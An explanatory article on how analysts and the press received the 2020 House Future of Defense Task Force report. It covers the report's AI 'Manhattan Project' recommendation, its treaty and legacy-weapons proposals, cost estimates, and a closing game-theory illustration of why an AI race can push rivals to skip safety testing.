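# Reception and criticism of the House Future of Defense Task Force report of 2020

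## What the task force was and what its report asked for, 2019–2020

The Future of Defense Task Force was a group of four Democrats and four Republicans in the US House of Representatives who studied how the American military should prepare for the next 30 to 50 years. They published their final report, the *Future of Defense Task Force Report 2020*, on 29 September 2020. They named China as the main long-term threat and urged the Pentagon to retire old weapons in favor of new technology. They also called on the country to win an "artificial intelligence race", with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during World War II, as the model. Readers mostly welcomed the bipartisanship. They were less sure that Congress would act on the advice or that the bomb was a sensible comparison for AI, and some worried that talk of a race would feed an arms race with China.

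### Origin, members and method

The task force belonged to the House Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House's version of the yearly defense policy law. The committee's chairman, Adam Smith, a Democrat from Washington state, and its senior Republican, Mac Thornberry of Texas, created the task force in October 2019 for three months, with the option of three more. Its job was to examine the Pentagon's "strategic priorities, capabilities and operational concepts" (operational concepts are plans for how forces would fight) and to assess the "national security innovation base", roughly the companies, laboratories and universities whose work ends up in weapons (House Armed Services Committee, 2019).

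Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, co-chaired the task force with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had served in the Navy. The other Democrats were Susan Davis, Chrissy Houlahan and Elissa Slotkin, and the other Republicans were Scott DesJarlais, Paul Mitchell and Michael Waltz. The even split and shared chair were unusual because the majority party normally holds the chair and most of the seats on House panels.

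The co-chairs thought Congress was too absorbed in the next budget. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Armed Services Committee Forms Task Force to Study Future Defense Needs*, Moulton complained to reporters that too few people were asking "big-picture, long-range questions". The Washington Examiner's *'We've both been downrange'* (2019) described both men as aware that their report might have limited effect, and Banks promised that they would keep working on the subject after the task force's mandate ended.

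Members held two public hearings, took briefings from about two dozen people and traveled to Southeast Asia, East Africa, security conferences in Halifax and Munich, and technology hubs around San Francisco and Boston. Speakers described a technology race from the first hearing, which is transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Theories of Victory* (2020). Moulton said in his opening statement that the country that won the race "will write humanity's values". Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, then testified that the main competition to focus on was "the tech race with China".

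The transcript of the second hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (2022), lists three witnesses, all from industry: Eric Fanning, the head of the aerospace trade association; Raj Shah, a startup chairman who had run the Pentagon's outreach to Silicon Valley; and Chris Brose, the chief strategy officer of the defense technology company Anduril. Some of their proposals went into the final report nearly unchanged. Shah suggested a tenfold increase in spending on the Pentagon's successful innovation offices, and the task force recommended a tenfold increase. The report's list of briefers is mostly officers, Pentagon officials and defense researchers. It includes nobody from the State Department, although the task force recommended that the State Department lead the national effort.

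Sources differ slightly on the report's date and length. The co-chairs' letter submitting it to Smith and Thornberry is dated 23 September 2020, while Brookings' *The Future of Defense Task Force's final report* (2020), the notice for a think-tank event with the co-chairs, puts the release on 29 September. The report's page numbers end at 81, but a Defense News story preserved in SD Québec's *Future Defense Task Force* (2020) gives the length as 87 pages, and The Black Vault's archive entry, *Future of Defense Task Force Report 2020*, gives 86. Covers and blank pages probably account for the difference.

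### What a committee report can do

The task force's report was advisory and had no force of law. It was a "committee print", a loose category that includes policy reports, committee rules, membership lists and draft bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publications of Congressional Committees* (2014). The members called their work a "white paper" and "the beginning of a difficult yet necessary conversation".

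Committees also issue a stronger kind of report, which accompanies a bill. The Armed Services Committees use these reports to direct a named official to do something by a set date. These directions are not legally binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the structure of the defense bill explains, but officials generally treat them as orders. The task force's report did not accompany a bill, so any recommendation that needed legal force had to be included in one.

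The obvious vehicle for the report's proposals was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy. It is long and reliably passes. The version for fiscal year 2025 contained 794 pages of policy provisions and authorizations, covering $883.7 billion in discretionary spending. The NDAA establishes or continues programs and sets out how much Congress may give them, but it does not provide the money.

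Money comes from appropriations acts, because the Constitution allows nothing to leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Each chamber has a separate Appropriations Committee, whose 12 subcommittees each draft one of the yearly spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations. Authorization and appropriation can follow quite different timetables. President Trump signed the NDAA for 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA*. The Pentagon's full-year funding came in separate legislation, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* records two lapses in funding before Congress enacted it.

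The task force's parent committee therefore had only partial power to carry out the task force's recommendations. Through the NDAA it could propose a study or a new rule for buying weapons. It could not fund a research program, and if it approved retiring an aircraft, appropriators could still provide money to keep it flying. Still, a companion Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process calls the law a fairly reliable guide, historically, to what Congress will later fund.

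### The findings on China, Russia and technology

The task force judged China the most significant economic and national security threat over the next 20 to 30 years. It considered Russia the most immediate threat because of its nuclear arsenal and its efforts to undermine Western governments, but expected Russia's weak economic prospects to reduce its power over the same period.

The task force's members objected to what the United States bought with its defense budget, but did not argue that the total was too small. By their figures, the country spent more than $730 billion on defense in 2019, against roughly $260 billion for China and $65 billion for Russia. They warned that, on the current course, 70 percent of the military's systems in 2030 would still be legacy platforms, meaning older types of ship, aircraft or other weapon that the military still pays to run or buy. China, meanwhile,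 was investing in cheaper weapons that could defeat expensive ones, such as anti-ship missiles. The members also cited a fall in the American share of the world's research and development spending, from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2017, and a rise in China's spending from about $200 billion in 2010 to nearly $500 billion in 2017.

Some of the report's claims rest on less evidence than their wording suggests. The members claimed a "consensus among national security experts" that China was gaining fast enough to overtake the United States militarily in as few as five years, but the footnote cites only one article in *The Atlantic*. The claim that American forces had lost nearly every simulated war with China over the previous decade rests on a book by Brose, one of the task force's witnesses.

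The members made their largest claim about artificial intelligence, writing that whichever nation won the AI race would hold a "critical, and perhaps insurmountable, military and economic advantage". They gave no source for this and did not define winning. The AI they described was fairly modest by later standards. They expected machines to soon beat people at speed, pattern recognition and analyzing large data sets. They listed intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, and autonomous vehicles as likely military uses. They cited China's 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030, as evidence of a rival in the race.

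In the same pages, the members also worried about facial recognition as a tool of repression, China's exports of surveillance equipment, and weapons that pick their own targets. Pentagon guidance required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons, and the members remarked that "appropriate" was open to broad interpretation. They did not discuss whether advanced AI might escape its makers' control.

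Parts of the report are less hawkish. It described the American and Chinese economies as closely bound together, said shared interests might help to avoid a "seemingly inevitable conflict", and suggested that diplomacy might serve better than more weapons. Any judgement of the report's race language has to take these passages into account, although the recommendations put the race first.

### The fourteen recommendations

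Most of the 14 recommendations have little to do with AI. Eight cover supply chains, cyber defense, voluntary national service, research funding, work with private companies, scientific education and recruitment, new ways of fighting, and a less cautious system for buying weapons. Three others, also outside the main controversy, call for stronger alliances, a new congressional authorization for the use of military force, and a national strategy led by a much larger State Department.

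Recommendation I, the Manhattan Project recommendation, drew the most argument. "Using the Manhattan Project as a model," it begins, the country "must undertake and win the artificial intelligence race". The task force wanted the United States to lead in inventing and deploying AI and also to set the standards for its use. It credited the Pentagon with investing more in AI and with creating a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread the technology, but thought that cultural resistance remained. Three measures follow:

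- Every major defense acquisition program must evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it receives funding.
- Every new program of that kind must be "AI-ready" and fit the networks that the Pentagon was planning to link all its forces.
- The Pentagon should gain more authority and ability to evaluate technologies that are already close to ready for use, so as to cut risk and cost and field them sooner.

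"Major defense acquisition program" is the legal category for the Pentagon's largest weapons purchases. The older text of the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* includes programs that the Secretary of Defense expects to need more than $300 million in 1990 dollars for research and testing. The current text, *10 U.S.C. § 4201*, raises this threshold to $1 billion in 2024 dollars, an increase even after inflation.

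All three measures are therefore rules for buying weapons. The first would have required the managers of a new crewed helicopter program, for example, to consider an uncrewed alternative, but they could still have chosen the crewed one. The recommendation specifies no sum of money and proposes no new laboratory or agency. A separate recommendation asks for more research spending, including at least one percent of gross domestic product for basic research, but reserves none of it for AI.

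The original Manhattan Project was a secret government program to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany could. The US Army took charge in 1942 and built industrial sites for it, along with a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan the following month. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, over five fiscal years. The task force mentioned the project elsewhere in its report as a success of public research funding and of immigrant scientists, but never specified which of its features an AI effort should copy. Analysts soon questioned the comparison.

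In Recommendation II, the task force asked the United States to lead in writing and ratifying a global treaty on civilian and military AI. Its members named three models: the Geneva Conventions, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war; the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapon; and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits which countries may have nuclear weapons. These treaties work in quite different ways, and the members did not choose among them. They wanted democracies to lead the drafting, and they called for a code of ethics with privacy protections and a text that governments could amend as the technology changed. They wanted all nations to sign, "especially those that are developing and employing AI", which has to include China, the rival in the race described in Recommendation I. The House could do little directly, since presidents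 negotiate treaties and only the Senate votes on whether to approve them.

In Recommendation IV, on old weapons, the task force wrote that Congress and the Pentagon "must identify, replace, and retire costly and ineffective legacy platforms". Congress would first commission two bodies to study how well legacy platforms would hold up against threats over the next 50 years. One would be the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the military, or a similar organization. The other would be the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Their studies would cover every service, including bases and the overall shape of the forces, and would propose where to invest. After the studies, a panel of representatives from Congress, the Pentagon and the defense industry would meet to recommend which platforms to retire, replace or rebuild.

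The recommendation names no weapon and sets no deadline for either stage, and the panel would include the industry that builds the weapons under review. The body of the report mentions an aircraft carrier only because Flournoy had asked in her testimony whether the Pentagon might buy more security by spending the price of one on drones, refueling, electronic warfare and long-range strike. The members repeated her question without answering it, and the press noticed that they had not named any system to cut.

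## First responses: bipartisan praise and doubts about Congress

Most of the coverage in the first week summarized the report. Medill National Security Zone's *Task force*, an article that Northwestern University's journalism school published with United Press International, describes the findings and main recommendations and quotes the co-chairs' press statements. The trade press differed mainly in emphasis. Defense Daily's *Bi-Partisan Future of Defense Task Force Advises 'Manhattan Project' on AI* emphasized artificial intelligence in its headline, while Inside Defense gave prominence to the "wholesale review" of older weapons. A few reporters added their own judgments, mostly doubts about Congress, although Banks in particular preferred to talk about the Pentagon. Longer critiques, such as Acquisition Talk's *Some problems with the Future of Defense Task Force report* (2020), followed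 in November.

### Agreement between the parties

The warmest praise came from the two men who had led the work. Moulton said in a statement that "America needs a plan" against Russia and China, and "This is it." He added, "For the first time, there is agreement among both parties in Congress." Banks called the report "the roadmap" for keeping American military supremacy and promised to work on carrying it out for the rest of his time on the committee. The National Guard Association's *House Report Focuses on China, Russia Threat* quoted both statements at length, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, ended its article with Moulton's. Neither outlet questioned his claim about Congress, although the report was signed by eight members of a single House committee and the Senate had no part in it.

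Adam Smith and Mac Thornberry, the committee's leaders, were not outside judges either, since they had created the task force. The co-chairs thanked them for their support in the opening letter of the Future of Defense Task Force's report. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* includes the 29 September release announcing the report's publication.

The New York Times focused more on how the agreement had come about, in an article that the Office of Rep. Seth Moulton reposted as *Pentagon Is Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns* (2020). The article points out that working with allies and writing global codes of ethics and privacy ran against the instincts of the Trump administration, which made it "more surprising" that the Republican members had signed. Banks told the paper that this was "a case of pushing for a different path at the Pentagon", but the Times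 did not quote him on the treaty. He avoided criticizing the White House and said that Trump had "been good for defense budgets". He also praised Ashton Carter, Barack Obama's last defense secretary, for starting initiatives to make the Pentagon adopt technology from private companies.

Banks explained his support for alliances better the next day, at the event with Moulton at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to Brookings, he used the example of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, arguing that the United States could not fight back against the company if the strongest US allies were buying from it. On this view, alliances are a way of competing with China, which a Republican hawk could easily support. The treaty recommendation is harder to explain this way, since the task force wanted every country developing AI to sign.

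Agreement between the parties could not be taken for granted that autumn, even on China. In the same week as the Future of Defense report, another House group, the China Task Force, issued a report with 82 findings and 430 recommendations. All 15 of its members were Republicans, a point the law firm flagged in its commentary on JD Supra. An evenly split panel that agreed on a shared text was therefore unusual, and at least one outside publication presented it that way. On 2 November, the day before the presidential election, the national security website War on the Rocks released an interview with the co-chairs, *Banks and Moulton on Military Might and the American Future* (Banks, Moulton and Evans, 2020). It was introduced as offering "a message of consensus" and an "escape from the drama".

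The consensus probably came more easily because much of the report was familiar. Joe Gould, writing in Defense News (2020), said the report "echoed the accepted wisdom" that the Pentagon had to invest more in modern technology and simplify how it bought things, or lose its edge. The consultancy behind OODA Loop told its members, mostly approvingly, that none of the 11 key findings would surprise them, since it had been reporting the same things. Banks, at a later event transcribed in Clark and Patt's *Rising to the Challenge* (2020), called the work an "entirely bipartisan effort" with few contentious issues.

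Nextgov's *Congressional Report Spotlights AI, Emerging Technologies as Future of National Security* compares the task force's work with that of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress set up in 2018. The article treats the two efforts as complementary and notes that both wanted more money for research and development. The overlap could mean that the diagnosis was right, or only that the panels were listening to similar people. Either way, earlier progress had been lacking, and if several groups had already given this advice, the task force needed some reason to expect a better result.

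### Doubts about the treaty

The Times was openly skeptical about the treaty recommendation. It argued that nuclear and chemical weapons had been "largely in the hands of nations", whereas criminals, terrorists and teenagers could get hold of cyberweapons and AI techniques. Treaties bind governments, so even if every government obeyed one, it might not restrain many dangerous users. The Trump administration, which would have had to negotiate the treaty, had also resisted similar agreements on cyberweapons and on AI more broadly.

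The objection is strong against a treaty meant to keep AI away from everyone who might misuse it, but weaker against limits on military uses, such as weapons that choose their own targets, because those limits would be useful even if they restrained only governments. The contrast with chemical weapons is also less clear than it seems, because members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the task force's three models, deals with such groups by requiring member governments to outlaw the banned activities at home. Copying software is far easier than making sarin, though, so the same approach would probably catch fewer offenders. The task force did not help its case by asking for a single treaty on civilian and military AI without saying which uses it most wanted to stop.

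MeriTalk was a little more hopeful. Its reporter linked the recommendation to the "Partnership for Defense", a "nascent effort" to discuss military AI internationally that had begun earlier in September. But that forum brought the United States together with friendly countries, so it could show that allies were willing to discuss common standards, which few people doubted, but not whether China would accept any.

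### Old weapons and their defenders

Several reporters found the same weakness in the legacy recommendation, which called for retiring old weapons but did not say which ones. The Times called the omission notable and explained that such efforts usually fail because cancelling a weapon may close a factory or a base, and members of Congress whose districts would lose the jobs can step in to save the weapon. It described the report as one of many in Congress on how fast the Pentagon was adopting new technology, and said most of them had run into this problem. Gould wrote in Defense News that lawmakers broadly favored modernization but often resisted efforts to retire "specific platforms".

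FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for a 'revolution' to prepare Pentagon for the future* is less enthusiastic about the report. It describes the report as "mostly just a list of recommendations", which the co-chairs hoped to turn into real change. Banks wanted a Pentagon that was "far less risk-averse", but some members of Congress and Pentagon leaders had long called for more risk-taking, "with limited results so far". The FedScoop reporter also noted that the task force had left the cuts to Congress and the NDAA, and so to the lawmakers with jobs to protect.

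The same article pointed out, as others did not, that the task force never mentioned the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in its passages on supply chains. This is the Pentagon's program for closing security holes in its contractors' computer systems. The omission is minor compared with the missing list of weapons, but the program was an existing attempt to deal with both cyber defense and supply chains, two of the task force's main themes.

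At Brookings, Moulton answered the complaint about unnamed weapons by saying that the task force had chosen to have a reputable outside organization study the old platforms, and so had stayed out of arguments about particular systems. His answer has some merit, because eight politicians were poorly placed after two public hearings to judge every ship and aircraft over a 50-year horizon, and some might not have signed a report that named one. But the members had agreed on the principle without facing the disagreement that usually defeats it, so their unanimity was weak evidence that Congress would vote for an actual cut.

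### The Brookings event

The co-chairs faced their most direct questioning on 30 September from Michael O'Hanlon, a defense specialist at Brookings. He asked how they would pay for the plan, whether the Pentagon needed structural reform, and what they would do about Congress, which protects expensive and obsolete bases and weapons.

Moulton said the plan was achievable even if the defense budget stopped growing after the pandemic, provided that the country made hard choices about what was obsolete. In GovCIO Media's *Defense Task Force Final Report Underscores Investment in AI*, he says that only getting rid of old weapons would give the Pentagon the "budgetary freedom" to pay for new technology. Much of the plan therefore depended on savings from the legacy recommendation, but the studies and the panel had no deadline, so those savings would come late, if at all.

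It is hard to tell how large the savings needed to be. Moulton said the aim was "literally to have a Manhattan Project-scale effort" on AI, rather than to spend a single-digit percentage of the budget on it, and he discouraged thinking about the plan only in numbers. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the original project cost an average of $4.4 billion a year in 2008 dollars. That is well under one percent of American defense spending in 2019, although it was a much heavier burden on the smaller economy of the 1940s. If Moulton meant the same sum of money, the Pentagon could have found it without retiring very much, but matching the original project's share of national effort would have cost several times more.

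Other parts of the plan would have cost little. Nextgov's *Lawmakers push for 'attitudinal' shift at the Pentagon in new report* (2020), which first ran in the trade magazine FCW, recalls a complaint Moulton made in February about the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology startups. The unit had a budget of $41 million, while the Pentagon's main advanced research agency, by his account, had started with the equivalent of $4.5 billion in today's money. A tenfold increase would have brought the unit's budget to $410 million, less than a tenth of one percent of defense spending.

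According to Nextgov, Banks told the audience that the plan was "a lot less about spending more money" and more about forcing the Pentagon to change its mindset. When O'Hanlon asked about structural reform, Moulton pointed to the Marine Corps, which was rethinking the basic assumptions behind its mission. Banks replied that the military already had enough legal flexibility to buy new technology and was failing to use it. He called the problem "far more attitudinal and far less structural". Nextgov also reported him saying that any real change would have to come from a defense secretary who took the report seriously, though he had little control over who that would be. President Trump dismissed his defense secretary, Mark Esper, less than six weeks later.

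If Banks was right, the task force needed a determined Pentagon leader more than new laws. But his explanation does not cover the weapons that Congress itself preserves, as O'Hanlon pointed out. Moulton said that the country was already losing the race with its rivals, and hoped that this message would "appropriately strike fear" into citizens and "our colleagues in Congress". He also thought it would help that the members had reached their conclusions together. Banks said that he did not know whether the report would change attitudes in Congress, but hoped that newer members like himself and Moulton would take the subject more seriously.

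These were fairly thin answers from two people asking Congress for "much more dramatic changes". A member who feared China could support modernizing the military and still defend the local factory. Congress had used a stronger remedy for military bases. In several rounds between 1988 and 2005, an independent commission drew up a list of closures that took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, so no member could save an individual base. The panel the task force proposed would only give advice. The co-chairs did have one practical option, which was to promote pieces of the report in later defense authorization bills, and Defense News reported that both planned to do so.

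### An endorsement from Silicon Valley

The clearest endorsement from outside Congress came from the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an association of technologists, investors and former national security and purchasing officials. In its *SVDG Reaction*, the group endorses the report's findings and call for a "whole-of-nation approach", and offers to help the task force carry out its recommendations. The group was not entirely independent of the task force. It had surveyed its members at Banks's request, and he later mentioned, in Clark and Patt's transcript, that the task force had heard from it during the study.

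The group used the survey to draw up the five proposals it considered most valuable. It wanted lighter buying rules, especially for companies new to defense work, and training and incentives for purchasing officials to use the flexible powers they already had. It also asked for more money for the Pentagon's innovation offices, better hiring and pay for scientists and engineers, and closer work with allies, including Japan and South Korea.

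People who invest in defense startups, or work for them, stand to gain from easier contracts and better-funded innovation offices. They also know firsthand how hard it is to sell to the Pentagon, so their complaints about the buying rules deserve some weight. Their second proposal fits Banks's view that officials were neglecting powers they already had. But the five proposals omit the Manhattan Project recommendation, which the task force had put first and the headlines had featured, and the retirement of old weapons, which Moulton was counting on to pay for new ones.

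## Objections in autumn 2020: the Manhattan Project comparison, the buying rules and the AI race

On 30 October 2020 Moulton and Banks discussed the report at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, with two of its defense analysts, Bryan Clark and Dan Patt. Both liked the report, and Patt called it "a real wake up call". But each doubted part of the Manhattan Project recommendation, and the co-chairs had to defend it in more detail than at Brookings. Three days later Eric Lofgren published a more critical response on Acquisition Talk, his daily blog on how the Pentagon buys weapons. A different worry, that trying to win an AI race could make the race more dangerous, appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many regulars write about risks from advanced AI.

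### Whether the bomb was a sensible model

Clark noticed a mismatch in the recommendation. The task force wanted the managers of the largest weapons programs to consider AI alternatives, which makes sense only if usable AI already exists. In the transcript he published with Patt, Clark said that AI "is already here" and that the remaining problem was adapting it to military use. He therefore thought a project meant to "generate something new" was "maybe not the right model", and he suggested a broader effort to get AI into more programs.

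Moulton disagreed. He argued that nuclear technology was new to most people in the 1940s, but physicists already knew about it, and their problem was to put it to use before the Germans did. He also liked that some of the work took place outside the military, for example at the University of Chicago.

Moulton was about half right. By 1939 physicists knew that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction, but nobody produced a self-sustaining one until December 1942, after the Army had taken charge. According to the Congressional Research Service, the project's managers also made two bomb fuels, uranium and plutonium, because they were unsure how well either production method would work. The spending records support Moulton better than the physics does. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at about $1.9 billion in the dollars of the time. Of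 that, 84 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which applied recent physics on an industrial scale to make the fuel, and 4 percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory.

This defense of the analogy doesn't fit the recommendation well, though. If the factories were the most important part of the Manhattan Project, an AI version should build something comparable, but the task force's three measures were rules for buying weapons. Moulton also told Clark that simply fitting existing AI into current military uses "would be going backwards", because the Pentagon first had to work out new ways of fighting. Clark agreed, but the bomb's builders had made the weapon first, and strategists spent the following decades arguing about what it was for.

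Lofgren objected in Acquisition Talk that the Manhattan Project had "basically a single technical objective", even though its scientists tried several routes to it. He asked what the equivalent for AI would be. Each AI system of the time did a narrow job, so the military would need many of them, possibly each with its own data, training and algorithms. The closest he came to a common objective was well-organized data and shared software tools that many teams could build on. He also thought a real AI Manhattan Project would fund weapons designed around AI from the start, instead of giving existing programs money to "sprinkle" some on.

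Moulton was not replying to Lofgren, and his remarks at Hudson do not supply the missing objective. In 2009, when some policymakers wanted a Manhattan Project for energy, the Congressional Research Service compared the programs on four points: funding, the sense of threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology. Moulton's argument about beating the Germans fits the second point, with China in Germany's place. The comparison fits badly on the other three. The recommendation had no budget, and there was no clear way to tell when "winning" had been achieved, as there was with a bomb test or a moon landing. The government was the only customer for an atomic bomb, whereas the task force itself observed that private companies now led the country's investment in research and development.

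The wartime project also had a political advantage that the co-chairs lacked. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". Its managers never had to defend their budget against members who wanted the money for a shipyard in their districts. The task force's plan needed open votes in Congress, and the co-chairs did not trust Congress to make cuts.

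Moulton's other argument, borrowed from former defense secretary Ashton Carter, concerned what the bomb's makers did after the war. Carter often said that they devoted their lives to preventing its use. Moulton wanted AI's developers to do the same, with the United States leading on "protocols and treaties". Many of the scientists did campaign for international control, but Edward Teller, one of the best known, pushed for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. Both sides therefore had the weapon long before the treaty, which makes the Manhattan Project a discouraging model for restraint.

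### Whether the buying rules could work

Banks thought the most significant line in the report might be the rule that every major defense acquisition program consider an AI or autonomous alternative. He argued that officials were neglecting the flexible powers they already had, so Congress had to act through the buying process, the one place where it could "actually force this revolution to occur".

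Patt doubted that the rule would go far enough. Major programs often "start with the old concept, and we improve the performance parameters", he said. If the Air Force wanted a new refueling aircraft, for example, the rule would make its managers compare a crewed tanker with an uncrewed one, but nobody would have to ask whether the Air Force could fight in a way that needed fewer tankers. Patt added that the Pentagon budgets by weapon program, while developing a new concept is exploratory and does not start from a specific requirement.

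Banks conceded that the rule was "just the start." He said Pentagon officials avoided risk because Congress "beats up on them" whenever a project fails. Moulton again cited the Marine Corps, whose commandant was deciding how marines should fight before deciding what to buy, though Moulton was not yet convinced by all of the commandant's theories. The Marine Corps example suggests that a determined leader can start with how to fight, but neither man answered Patt's question about how to budget for that work.

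The report contained a better answer than the one they gave. In a separate recommendation, the task force asked for more money for war games, large exercises and prototypes to test new concepts. It also wanted the Pentagon to copy Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works directly with the people who use its products. Moulton told the Hudson audience that Kessel Run's young programmers had built a simple, cheap supply system for the F-35 fighter while the main contractor kept failing to improve its own. He had then heard the Pentagon was considering canceling the unit. If he was right, protecting a few groups like this one might have done more to solve the problem Patt raised than any rule about major programs.

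Lofgren complained that the task force would take too long to influence a budget. The budget for fiscal year 2021, which began on 1 October 2020, was already before Congress, and the Pentagon was preparing the one for 2022. The task force could therefore hope to shape the 2023 budget at the earliest, and the proposed studies might push that to 2024 or 2025. He conceded that Congress could "sort of" still rearrange the 2021 budget or create a large innovation fund if it wanted to.

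He was also "pretty underwhelmed" that the task force wanted RAND or a similar body, along with Congress's auditors, to identify the weapons to retire. He thought highly of RAND but considered it too institutional to propose anything drastic. Above all, he wanted a specific number, such as an order to move a set amount in the Pentagon's multiyear spending plan to new technology by the 2022 budget. He expected that without one the Pentagon would fall short or put on more "innovation theater".

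This is fair to the legacy recommendation but not to the whole report. The task force also wanted each military service to spend at least one percent of its budget on integrating new technologies, and wanted science and technology research to reach 3.4 percent of all defense spending. Based on 2019 defense spending of about $730 billion, the first target comes to as much as $7 billion a year and the second to nearly $25 billion. But neither target had a deadline or a matching list of cuts, and "integrating new technologies" is vague enough that a service could probably count work it was already doing.

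### Lofgren's figures

Lofgren estimated that a Manhattan Project for AI would cost "perhaps $5B per year" by adjusting the $2 billion spent between 1942 and 1945 for inflation. His estimate is reasonable but low. The Congressional Research Service's average of $4.4 billion a year in 2008 dollars is about $5.3 billion in 2020 dollars. Brookings puts the total at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars over four years. That is $5.4 billion a year, or between $8 billion and $9 billion in 2020 dollars. Most of the gap comes from the choice of price index. Brookings multiplies the wartime dollars by about 11 to reach 1996 prices, while the Congressional Research Service multiplies them by 10 to reach 2008 prices, despite 12 more years of inflation.

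The figure is much larger when measured against the economy. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of gross domestic product at its peak. The same share in 2019 would have been roughly $85 billion, more than a tenth of American defense spending.

Lofgren had heard that some Pentagon officials were planning to propose an AI fund of about $200 million, or 4 percent of his $5 billion figure for a Manhattan Project. They had wanted more, he wrote, but thought $1 billion or above was politically unrealistic, "even though Congress itself used the term Manhattan Project". By his count, Congress was adding $2.4 billion for older types of ship, $1.2 billion for F-35s and $344 million for MQ-9 drones. These additions total about $3.9 billion, nearly 20 times the proposed AI fund and almost four-fifths of his $5 billion.

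The F-35 was still in production and many officers considered it essential, so a reader could reasonably refuse to call it a legacy platform. Without it, the total is still $2.7 billion, nearly 14 times the fund. The list also includes the MQ-9, which flies without a pilot on board. Uncrewed aircraft can become outdated too, and a rule favoring autonomous alternatives would not account for that.

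The Pentagon also spent far more on AI than the $200 million. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020. That sum was arguably large enough for a Manhattan Project, but hardly anyone would have called it one, because the money went to many separate efforts. This seems to me the best evidence for Lofgren's point about a single objective.

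His figures do support his political conclusion. He thought the task force's members might be earnest but could not persuade the rest of Congress, especially the appropriators. Military leaders who wanted to move money to new technology would notice this. If their proposals seemed unlikely to win support in Congress, budget officials in the Pentagon and the White House might oppose them before Congress saw them.

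### The case for letting outsiders choose

The co-chairs replied to complaints like Lofgren's that they distrusted Congress as much as he did. At Hudson, Banks said of retiring old weapons, "If you leave this decision up to Congress, it will never happen." Moulton apologized for not having more confidence in Congress and said this was why the task force had wanted someone else to study the question. He said cost was one test the studies would have to apply.

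Both co-chairs said they had faced pressure. Friends in industry had worried from the beginning that the task force would name particular programs, and Moulton said colleagues on the Armed Services Committee had worried too. All eight task force members had defense interests in their districts. The co-chairs said the eight had still agreed on this recommendation without any debate, although it was probably the most controversial in the report.

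An outside study can help a politician who privately wants to make a cut, because someone else has taken responsibility for the choice, but it is much less useful with a member who wants to keep the weapon. Banks suggested that most colleagues would change their minds if they saw the classified briefings the task force had received, which is hard to reconcile with his view that Congress would never make the cuts.

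Lofgren's spending target might have served the co-chairs better than they acknowledged. Congress could have ordered the services to free a fixed sum by a fixed date and let them propose the cuts. No member of the task force would have had to name a ship or an aircraft, and a service that missed the target would have had to explain why. Congress could still have rejected the cuts one at a time, but everyone would have known the size of the shortfall.

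### How a race can leave both sides less safe

*AI race considerations in a report by the U.S. House Committee* is a short LessWrong post that its writer described as "quick and dirty" and the work of one morning. The writer accepted the task force's view that China would grow in power and technical skill, but called the report's language "heavily adversarial" and said it emphasized winning an AI race rather than finding ways to avoid "Red Queen races", in which all sides work hard but none gains an advantage. The writer considered the language a warning sign of "potentially more heated AI races to come", and also criticized the task force for ignoring Europe's capabilities and the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

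The writer did not explain why a race would be dangerous. Scharre gives the two main reasons, though his subject is military AI in general, not the task force.

The first is what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One country builds better weapons to protect itself. Its rival cannot be sure that the weapons are defensive, feels less safe, and builds its own. The first country then loses its advantage, and both have spent the money. AI may also lead them into a worse kind of war. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same, and a crisis could escalate before leaders on either side understand it.

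The second reason concerns safety testing, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the United States and China are equally good at building a powerful AI system. Each can test it fully or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if only one rushes, that country always wins. But a rushed system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both countries. Count winning as worth 100 points, losing as 20 and disaster as 0. The average results are:

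| | China tests fully | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US tests fully** | 60 each | US 16, China 80 |
| **US rushes** | US 80, China 16 | 48 each |

The United States scores higher by rushing, whatever China does. It gets 80 instead of 60 if China is careful, and 48 instead of 16 if China rushes. China faces the same choice, so both rush and each gets 48, although each would have got 60 if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

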